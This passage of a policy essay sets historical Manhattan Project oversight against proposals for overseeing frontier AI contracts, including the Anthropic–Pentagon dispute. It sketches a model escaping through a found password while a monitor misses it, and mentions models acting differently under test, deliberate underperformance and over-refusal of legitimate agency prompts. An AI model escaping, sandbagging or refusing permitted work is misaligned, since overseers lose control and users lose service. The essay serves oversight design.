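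| Process | Reactors and chemical separation | Training methods, computing power, tools and network access |
| Unknowns | Whether by-products would poison the pile | Abilities that smaller models did not show; whether the model behaves differently when it notices a test |
| Worst accident | Loss of cooling, second by second | An escape or theft, step by step, with the time staff have to react |
| Margin | Wide distances and, in the finished reactor, spare channels | Isolation and monitoring built for a more capable model than expected |
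| Routine harm | Vented gas and stored waste | Likely misuse and faults in everyday operation |
| Fixed procedures | Two months of storage | Tests and waiting periods that nobody may shorten without agreement |
| Dissent | Du Pont's wish for more intermediate steps | Each signatory's written objections |

The accident section would take the most work. It might begin with a model that has a live internet connection during a hacking exercise. The model finds a password for an outside server and copies its tools there. An automated monitor raises no alarm, and staff don't read the logs until the next morning. For each step, the section would list what should stop the model, whether anyone had tested that safeguard, and what would happen if it failed.

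The claims have to be specific enough to be proved false. Cotra observes that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. A reviewer can do little with "We monitor our models closely", but can test a claim that the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 staged escape attempts by staging them. Passing this test would not prove that the monitor could catch a model more cunning than the people staging the attempts, and the memorandum should list that among the unknowns.

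### Who signs

The Hanford memorandum had places for three signatures, but all three organisations were working to make plutonium. A frontier model needs at least two signatories with no stake in finishing it. These could be a government testing body outside the sponsoring agency and a private evaluator whose funding does not depend on the developer or the sponsor. The developer's chief executive and head of training should both sign, so that neither can later blame the other for an omission. The sponsor should also sign, because it usually sets the deadline.

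Each outside signatory should state separately whether the risk is acceptable and whether the evidence supports that judgement. In its reviews, METR twice broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it, and a signature recording only "approved" would have hidden its reservations about the argument.

The reviewers would first sign before the main training run, while the plan is still easy to change. They would sign again before staff start using the model widely and before any release. Hanford's engineers faced a similar deadline because once a reactor had run, it would be too radioactive to repair for months. The AI equivalent is when the model's weights leave the developer's control. Inspectors with statutory powers could add to this system, but a contract can start it without a new law.

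### What stops the work

Voluntary promises to stop have not lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a critic's complaint that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in 2026. But they can also speed up again whenever they choose, and a contract could set the triggers for these decisions in advance.

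| Trigger | What stops | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts on an outside system without permission | All work that gives it network access | Finding the cause and retesting the isolation |
| A test finds an ability above the limit in the memorandum | Further training and wider use | A new accident analysis and stronger safeguards |
| A safeguard performs worse than claimed | Any use that depends on it | A passed retest or a replacement |
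| Staff shorten a fixed procedure | The step that followed it | Restoring the procedure, or agreement to change it |
| A reviewer loses promised access | The next stage of the project | Restoring access and reviewing the missed period |

The developer should not be the only judge of whether it has reached a trigger. Where the evidence is as ambiguous as it was for Anthropic's early warning threshold, a contract could treat a threshold as crossed once an outside signatory explains why it plausibly has been. This would cause some unnecessary halts, but the alternative is to wait for certainty about a model that may be improving faster than anyone can evaluate it.

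Either outside signatory could order an immediate halt of, say, seven days. Extending it would require the agreement of both, or a ruling from a technical panel chosen by the parties at signing. The developer could appeal, but work would remain stopped during the appeal, and the sponsor could not overrule the halt alone. This procedure provides a way to handle a refusal, which the Hanford memorandum lacked. It also prevents one overcautious reviewer from blocking a project indefinitely.

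Stopping a training run is physically easier than stopping a reactor was at Hanford. After the control rods went in, the uranium still produced about a tenth of its full heat and needed cooling. A developer can save a partly trained model and switch off the computers, and the stored copy will not change while people investigate. Most of the cost of a halt comes from idle equipment and lost time. Where the government is paying for the run, the contract should reimburse that cost so that the developer's staff are not punished for reporting a problem, unless the developer caused the halt by breaking the terms.

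## Keeping legislators, auditors and inspectors able to look in

A reviewer with the power to halt work still needs honest test results and a sponsor that keeps to the contract. The best-known wartime check on contractors and their military sponsors was a Senate committee. It exposed false inspection records at two large manufacturers, but its chairman agreed after a short telephone call not to ask about the plutonium plant.

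### The Truman Committee

In February 1941 Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, asked the Senate to investigate defence contracts. Congress had hastily voted more than $10.5 billion for rearmament. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* quotes him recalling building materials spoiling in the snow while hundreds of men stood around "collecting their pay". He also thought big companies were getting too much of the work.

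On 1 March the Senate unanimously approved a seven-member committee with $15,000 to hire staff and investigate, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Its mandate covered the buying and building of munitions, ships, aircraft, plants and other defence facilities, which was broad enough to include an atomic factory.

Before Hugh Fulton took the job of Truman's chief counsel, he asked whether the inquiry would be a whitewash, according to *Keeping Watch on the Home Front* from the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan. Fulton and a team of young lawyers helped the senators visit sites, hold hearings and write reports. Thousands of people wrote in after Truman appealed on the radio for facts about irregularities.

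The committee could not cancel a contract, so it relied heavily on publicity. It first investigated nine army camps. At one, the contractor had broken a ban on subcontracting and doubled its profit. At another, a 17-mile railway meant for building materials was not ready in time to carry them. The Army then changed how it awarded contracts.

Defense Media Network credits the camp inquiry with saving $250 million, and the U.S. Senate Historical Office credits the whole committee with saving billions. Both figures are uncertain because nobody knows what the Army would have spent without the committee. They also leave out the downsides of an investigation, such as lost production, and neither measures safety. The committee was also a political body that could choose which subjects to avoid, and critics complained that it avoided allegations of racial discrimination by military contractors.

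### Engines at Lockland

Wright Aeronautical's factory at Lockland, near Cincinnati, built the R-2600 engine used in B-25 bombers. The Army Air Forces had given the plant an "A" inspection rating, which made the company mainly responsible for inspecting its own engines and left a small Army staff to make spot checks. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) cites testimony that the plant earned the rating under a highly capable chief inspector who left soon afterwards, but the plant kept the rating.

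In January 1943 some of the Army's inspectors complained to the committee. According to HistoryNet, Wright would not let them use its precision instruments, so they had to judge parts by eye. When they rejected something, the company appealed to their superiors, who always sided with it. An Army general looked into the complaints and reported that nothing was wrong.

The committee took 1,300 pages of testimony. Its report, quoted in Time's *Truman v. a Giant*, accused Wright of falsifying tests, forging inspection reports and destroying records. It found that the Army had transferred inspectors for refusing faulty material, and that a major part failed in more than a quarter of the engines during a three-hour test run. Those failures may only mean that the test was catching bad engines, but inspectors also found faults in three engines already crated for shipping, including a gear with a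 broken tooth. The head of Wright's parent company said he did not consider these three engines defective.

The Air Forces acted quickly once the senators had heard the witnesses. In April a board appointed by Robert Lovett, the Assistant Secretary of War for Air, visited the plant and found unsafe material in finished engines. The Air Forces removed the "A" rating, restored the full running-in time for new engines and ordered three months' deliveries re-inspected. About 30 per cent of the re-inspected spare parts were outside blueprint tolerances.

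Stricter inspection reduced output at Lockland. The plant completed 829 of the 1,700 engines scheduled for May, and Time later reported that output had fallen 85 per cent from its March peak. The Navy protested that its R-2600s were performing well and that the lost production was out of proportion to the faults.

The Navy may have been right. The Army studied engines built at Lockland between January and April 1943, found that they had averaged 669 hours of flying time, and judged them satisfactory. But an average can hide a few early failures, and the Army was assessing a problem that its own officers had allowed. According to HistoryNet, the engines almost certainly killed airmen, though nobody has identified a particular crash. Truman blamed them for deaths in training planes, but none of those planes used this engine.

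In April 1944 a court-martial convicted three Army officers of neglecting their inspection duties and sentenced them to dismissal, subject to review. It acquitted them of conspiracy and of lying to the committee, according to The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944). HistoryNet reports that they went to the military prison at Leavenworth, but the newspaper's account of the sentence mentions only dismissal. The Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its officers, then dropped the case.

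Army inspectors at Lockland knew about the bad parts and tried to reject them, but failed because the officers who controlled their jobs also wanted engines. Some Army officials called writing to elected representatives about such problems "insubordination". A government that stations staff inside an AI company could easily repeat this mistake if those staff report to the office waiting for the model. The "A" rating is also a warning, because a developer's good safety record may depend on a few people who later leave. If they do, any lighter inspection the developer has earned should lapse until someone has checked their replacements.

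### Steel plates from the Irvin Works

In March 1943 the committee heard evidence about Carnegie-Illinois Steel, a United States Steel subsidiary that made ship plates at its Irvin Works. The most damaging evidence came from signed statements by the company's own employees, which the trade magazine Steel (1943) reported in detail.

George Dye, a supervisor of inspection, wrote that he had known since July 1942 that the mill was shipping bad plates to Navy and merchant shipyards. He had repeatedly told his superiors. At first the chief metallurgist told him to reject all the bad plates, but Dye later received instructions to "go easy on rejections". The metallurgist denied giving that order.

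Staff falsified two kinds of record. One was the results of tensile tests, which measure how hard a piece of steel can be pulled before it breaks. If a result fell just short of the specification, they wrote down a higher one. A general foreman estimated that about 5 per cent of the recorded tests were fake, and two metallurgists admitted to the committee that they had adjusted results by as much as 2,000 pounds.

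The other was the chemical analysis of each heat, or furnace batch. Workers often miscopied heat numbers, so an inspector might ask about a batch that did not exist. Irene Pasternak, who kept the analysis book, explained that staff then invented an analysis and marked it with an F for "fake". Some of these entries covered only a clerical error, but others replaced a real analysis that had failed the specification.

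Benjamin Fairless, the president of United States Steel, told the senators that he was as shocked as they were and that the practice had stopped. He pointed out that staff could have asked customers whether they would accept steel that fell slightly short. Truman and his colleagues thought executives should have become suspicious when there were fewer rejections than normal. The same test is useful for AI, since a long run of perfect safety results may mean that somebody has stopped reporting the bad ones.

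A grand jury indicted Carnegie-Illinois Steel in May 1943 for destroying test reports on the night of 17 March, according to Papers Past's *Steel Company Charged*. A year later a jury acquitted the company of falsely certifying plates, and the judge directed an acquittal on the charge of destroying records. After the verdict, the company said it had proved that the plates met their specifications and that no witness had ever testified to defective ones. The claim about witnesses is hard to reconcile with Dye's statement to the committee.

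The steel plates in the case may well have been sound. But a shipyard relies on test records when it buys steel, and once the mill's staff invent some of them, the shipyard can't tell which plates to trust. Likewise, if an AI developer recorded a failed safety test as a pass because its engineers were sure the model was fine, inspectors couldn't tell which of its other results to trust.

### The telephone call about Pasco

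In June 1943 an assistant on the Truman committee's staff wrote to the War Department about a plant at Pasco, Washington, which was the Hanford works. The committee had heard that machinery was being moved there from an unused plant in Minneapolis. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June and told him that the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman stopped him almost at once, saying "You don't need to tell me anything else," according to the transcript in Stoff's *Manhattan Project* (1991), a collection of documents.

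The committee still had some interest in the project. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, recalled in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that it once decided to visit Pasco and the department refused. His memorandum also describes how the department paid for the bomb with funds that Congress had voted to the Army Corps of Engineers and money from a budget line called "Expediting Production". Officials mentioned the project in general terms to a few appropriations committee members in closed sessions.

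In 1944 the administration wanted $800 million for the Manhattan Project and decided to tell the leaders of Congress what the money was for. The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, found that only seven or eight legislators knew. One senator was invited to the briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson found no sign in the floor debates that anyone questioned the funding.

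By February 1945 the Manhattan Project was becoming hard to keep secret, because 120,000 people worked on it and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who inspected military sites at his own expense, threatened to demand an investigation unless he was told more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues at a meeting that he did not know the nature of the project. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Engel visited Oak Ridge after Roosevelt's death.

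All these questions were about money. Members could hardly ask about radiation from a plant whose purpose they did not know, and Hanford's iodine releases had already begun by the time of Patterson's memorandum. The Truman Committee might have missed the releases even with full access, since its lawyers were looking mainly for waste and fraud. But at Lockland it had got its technical knowledge from inspectors who wrote to it. A Hanford worker worried about the shortened storage time had no outside body like the committee to approach.

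### The case for telling so few

The security argument was strong because even the existence of a large American programme was valuable information. The project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Legislators could be careless too. House Speaker Sam Rayburn recalled that one of the few members who knew the secret had apparently just told a reporter, and that he had to talk the reporter out of publishing it. Patterson complained that Engel had dictated a letter about the project to a stenographer.

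Secrecy also made the work faster. General Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, which Atomic Archive considers an overwhelming advantage. A congressional fight over Hanford's cost might have delayed the bomb by months.

Excluding Congress did not protect the project from spies, however. In 1944 the project's own historians believed it had escaped serious espionage, but Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, points out that they were wrong. The scientists who passed secrets to Moscow already worked inside the project. This suggests that briefing another five or six carefully chosen people would have added little to the risk, though it does not prove that briefing all 531 members of Congress would have been safe.

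The choice of legislators was a bigger problem than their number. Stimson briefed the leaders who could deliver the money and discourage debate, and they did both. None of them was responsible for finding faults. Patterson suggested sending two senators and two congressmen to view the main plants. He wanted people of outstanding "discretion and reliability" but did not ask for anyone who understood industrial hazards.

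### What current laws can reach

Several American states now require AI developers to report on safety, but these laws are weakest when the federal government is the customer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including those they never sell.

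SB 53 contains some large exemptions. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", and developers can redact published documents to protect national security. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract, so a federal contracting officer could override part of a California safety law by writing a secrecy clause. To avoid this, the federal contract should state that the developer may still make its state reports, with any classified details going to a cleared federal office instead.

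New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could have caught invented test results like those at the Irvin Works. But a state can't give its officials or a private auditor a federal security clearance, and a company that showed them classified work would be breaking federal law. The auditor should at least have to state which parts of the company it could not enter.

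The European Union has stronger powers over models on its own market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. These powers apply to a model sold in Europe even if the Pentagon also uses it. But the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission would therefore have no power over a version built only for an American classified network. Some lawyers argue that, even for commercial models, the research exemption covers tests in which AI agents escaped and hacked other systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

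That leaves federal bodies, whose staff can get clearances. Three of them could use the Inspector General Act and two sections of defence law, 10 U.S.C. 4022 and 10 U.S.C. 119, to look into a secret Pentagon project.

| Body | What it can ask for | Who can limit its access |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's inspector general | Department records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | The Secretary of Defense, on national security grounds, with notice to Congress |
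| Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress | Records of most prototype agreements worth over $5 million | A senior contracting official, who can waive the clause after notifying Congress |
| Armed services and appropriations committees | Notice before a special access programme (a project with extra secrecy) begins, and yearly reports | The Secretary of Defense, who can restrict sensitive details to the committees' leaders |

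These rights are much stronger than any Truman had at Hanford, because officials who block an inquiry now usually have to tell someone in Congress. But the rules still allow a secretary to restrict the details to a dozen or so congressional leaders, not many more than knew about the bomb in 1944. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than they seem. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. Legislators, auditors and inspectors all have more experience with money than with machine learning, so they would need to borrow technical staff who do not work for the developer.

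### The bill Anthropic circulated

Only Congress can create a right of access that covers both commercial and classified models, so the details of any federal bill matter. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

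The draft would not require outside evaluators to hold a licence. This has a practical advantage, because few organisations can test frontier models and a slow licensing process could leave developers with nobody to hire. But if developers can choose among unlicensed evaluators, some evaluators may compete by being lenient, and they would have no licence to lose. The Air Forces, by contrast, could withdraw Lockland's rating.

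The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This test seems too strict, although developers have reason to want a strict one, since an official could otherwise hold up a product for political reasons. The test would probably not have stopped Hanford's iodine releases, because the harm was slow and uncertain, or the engines at Lockland, where inspectors had good evidence of broken parts but none of an approaching disaster. It also works badly when the government is the sponsor, because the government would have to go to court against a project it was paying for.

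The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and could reach classified work that states cannot. But Congress should have the federal reports and audits running before it removes the state ones, or developers could owe neither for a time.

### A minimum for secret projects

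Some AI work for the government will have to be secret, and most legislators will not know about it. At a minimum, the sponsor should ensure that a few people whose job is to find faults do know. A statute would be the firmest basis for this, but a department can also agree to it in its contract with the developer.

The contract should first name the committees to be briefed, because an official who decides whom to brief will tend to pick supporters. It could list two committees in each chamber, one that funds the project and one that does not. The leaders of both parties on each committee would receive the hazard memorandum and every reviewer's objections, and each would choose a cleared staff member to read the technical detail. That comes to 16 people if nobody sits on two of the committees. They could ask the safety questions that nobody asked in 1945, and refuse the next year's money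 if the answers were poor.

The project also needs a security-cleared auditor that reports to those committees. The Government Accountability Office could do this with technical help. The auditor's staff should be able to interview employees alone. They should also be able to run tests on the developer's equipment, since the inspectors at Lockland could do little without Wright's instruments. Neither the developer nor the sponsor should have any say over the staff's pay, postings or clearances.

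The auditor would need to repeat only a sample of the tests. Suppose that 5 per cent of a developer's recorded results are false, as the foreman estimated at the Irvin Works. If the auditor re-runs 20 tests chosen at random, and a re-run always exposes a false record, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 60 tests it rises to about 95 per cent. Real audits would be somewhat less likely to find one because AI models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would need the original logs and the exact version of the model. The auditor must also choose the tests, or the developer will offer the ones it knows are sound.

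The developer should have to report serious incidents to the auditor and the committees at the same time as it tells the sponsor. New York's 72-hour limit would be reasonable, shortened to a few hours if a model has reached an outside network. The duty should cover near misses and any discovery of altered test records, even if the model later turns out to be safe. Once a year the auditor could publish the number of incidents and the number still unresolved, without naming the project. If secrecy prevents that, the auditor should give the figures to every member of the named committees, so that the record survives a change of chairman.

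## Settling disputes over how the technology is used

An audit can show that a project is unsafe or dishonestly run, but a contractor may also object to how the customer intends to use the result, even if the project is going to plan. In wartime, a contractor could refuse the contract, bargain over its terms or leave decisions about use to the government. Its scientists could protest or resign. The government could try to persuade an unwilling firm, compel it to comply or find another.

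### Compulsory orders and plant seizures

From September 1940, section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act let the President order a company to make military goods at a fair price. The company had to put the order ahead of its other work. If it refused, the government could take over the plant, and those responsible risked three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 strengthened officials' control over scarce materials, so a firm without a priority rating might struggle to get steel or copper.

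The most famous seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer that refused in 1944 to extend a union contract as the War Labor Board had ordered. In April soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. The government soon returned the business, then seized part of it again in December. A district judge ruled against the second seizure in January 1945, but an appeals court reversed him in June. Most other wartime seizures also arose from labour disputes, not from objections to a weapon.

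These powers were poorly suited to research. Section 9 covered goods that a firm usually made or was capable of making, and it was doubtful whether that included a new chemical element. Soldiers could keep a warehouse open, but if an unwilling research team failed to solve a problem, it was hard to prove that the team had not tried.

OSRD and its contractors mostly bargained instead, as they had when companies refused the first patent clause. The Army also bargained with du Pont over Hanford. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, du Pont lent engineers to the University of Chicago in August and September 1942 without knowing what the work was for. When it found out in November, it asked the government to compare the plutonium process with two rivals before it committed. The government formed a five-member committee, including three borrowed du Pont employees,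 which spent six days reviewing the three processes. The government then asked du Pont again, and the company accepted after repeating that it was reluctant.

Du Pont did not try to influence how the government would use the plutonium. It recorded that it had no knowledge of, and "no opinion" on, whether plutonium would work as a weapon, how much a weapon would need, or whether anyone could safely handle large quantities of it. Its job ended when it delivered the material at the plant, and the government took full responsibility from then on.

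This division of responsibility was clear, but an AI developer could not easily copy it. Unlike plutonium's, a model's behaviour depends heavily on how its developer trained it, so the developer may know better than the customer where it is likely to fail. A developer can leave military policy to the government, but it should not claim to have no opinion on whether its model can do the job.

### The scientists' dissent of 1945

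James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, had joined the Manhattan Project on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to a senior policymaker before the government used it. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven scientists at the laboratory that wrote the Franck Report.

The committee argued against a surprise attack on Japan. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might consider using it, with the support of other nations and the American public. The committee feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race.

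Franck and Arthur Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June. They did not get to see Secretary of War Stimson, so they left it with his office, along with a note in which Compton pointed out that the report did not discuss the lives a quick end to the war might save.

The report arrived after the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, had recommended on 1 June using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's scientific panel then considered alternatives. On 16 June its four members, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They may have been right, since a demonstration could have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved. But all four had leading roles in the project, so they were not neutral judges of the dissenters'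 case.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on Franck's committee, had already taken his objections outside the project. On 28 May he put them to James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, but did not persuade him. In July Szilard circulated a petition to the President, and the final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

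Because the petition was secret, it had to go through Army channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan District on 24 July. Nichols sent it to General Groves the next day, when the War Department issued the order to drop the bomb. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference and apparently never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

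Faster delivery might not have changed anything, because the signatories did not speak for all their colleagues. In a July poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory, 46 per cent chose the most popular of five options, a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. The phrase could mean a harmless display or an attack on a military target. Even so, a secret channel run by people committed to using the bomb was a poor way to bring objections to the President.

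Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme. By his own later account, he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not consider his reasons when deciding whether to stay.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, involved similar questions. But Anthropic is a company with its own investors and customers, and it could argue in public.

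The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed the department to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting the system decide to kill without a person involved. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While those limits were in force, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the 2025 prototype agreement.

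In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
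| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused |
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her |
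| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate exclusion |
| 27 August | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upheld the separate exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI can do things that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objections were not purely technical.

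Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at the meeting on 24 February but said no supplier could have a veto over the department. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael added security reasons. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company wanted an approval role in operations, had become hostile in the press and had questioned how the military used Claude.

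The last complaint concerned an Anthropic executive's remark to a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department before it acted that Anthropic did not object to that use. On the approval role, Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

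Much of the security case weakened in court. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the department had it, or see the department's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei about their contract talks, saying "we are very close here", which an official who truly feared sabotage would probably not have written.

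One serious remaining worry was that a company that objects to certain uses could train the next version of its model to perform badly at them. The department tests each version before using it, but testers may miss a well-hidden flaw. The risk applies to every developer, though, and Anthropic had at least stated its objections openly.

### The government's threats and the court rulings

At the February meeting Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that continues some of the wartime powers. The act lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Lin noted that this threat contradicted treating Anthropic as a danger to national security, since using the act would have meant that the company was essential to it.

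Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so no court ruled on whether the act could have removed Anthropic's limits. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not sell. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were part of its regular terms. Hegseth's department could have replied that the two sides had negotiated special terms for Claude Gov rather than accepting its regular ones. Even if the government had won, it would have gained the right to use an existing model but not Anthropic's willing work on the next one.

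Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic under two laws with different definitions. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She left the department free to choose another supplier. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her final order permanently blocks the measures Anthropic challenged.

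The other law, from 2018, is broader. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority read it to cover "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The judges in the majority held that Anthropic did this when it shaped Claude's behaviour through training, though they accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. They also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

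Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts' rulings on section 3252 and the 2018 law are compatible, because the laws use different definitions and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin on the definition in section 3252. Their views on motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin had a good deal of direct evidence for hers, since Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and Michael's memorandum listed the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation. But the majority was right that the dispute began with a contract term, and a department with an urgent need may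 reasonably refuse to rely on a supplier that will not accept its terms.

The majority's reading is troubling for safety. All developers shape their models through training, and most train them to refuse some requests. If an openly stated limit can make a company a supply chain risk, developers have a reason not to put in writing what their models are unfit to do. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but an overseer also needs suppliers to disclose their products' weaknesses.

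By 20 November, the full Washington court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would, citing three major cases since 2018, a small sample, in which the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. In early December both rulings therefore seemed to stand. The wider ban was blocked, but the department could still keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

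Other parts of the government had meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. Lin cites news reports from April that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the company's Mythos model. This suggests that some officials trusted the company's technology, whatever they thought of its contract terms.

### OpenAI's agreement and the draft civilian clause

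On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the department had shown "a deep respect for safety" (quoted in Dubach, *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*).

OpenAI published parts of the contract. The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the parties added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its staff with security clearances stay involved.

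In a leaked message to employees, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the work, but he had a point about the weapons clause. If it applies only where existing rules already require human control, it adds little beyond a right to complain that the department has broken the contract. The effect of the surveillance wording also depends on what officials mean by "intentional".

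In practice, though, OpenAI may have the stronger position. Anthropic's written limits were stricter, but it had no way of detecting a breach. A developer that runs the system itself has a better chance of noticing and stopping a forbidden use. The department therefore seems to have allowed OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had, even though it had cited fears of such control as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

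Civilian agencies may face the same issue. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, sought comment on a draft clause that would require AI suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The clause would also bar the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

Officials have some reason to want this. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency thought the refusals were malicious. But refusing to help design a pathogen could also count as a discretionary policy. A better clause would require suppliers to provide a suitable version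 for authorised staff and let suppliers keep their safeguards for all other users.

### Who should decide

Hegseth's view that an elected government should decide on all lawful uses has a strong democratic basis. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders cannot plan an operation around permission that a supplier might withdraw. If every developer wrote its own rules of war, the limits on an attack might depend on whose model the military had bought. The freedom that let Anthropic refuse to support mass surveillance would also let another company refuse work that might harm its investors.

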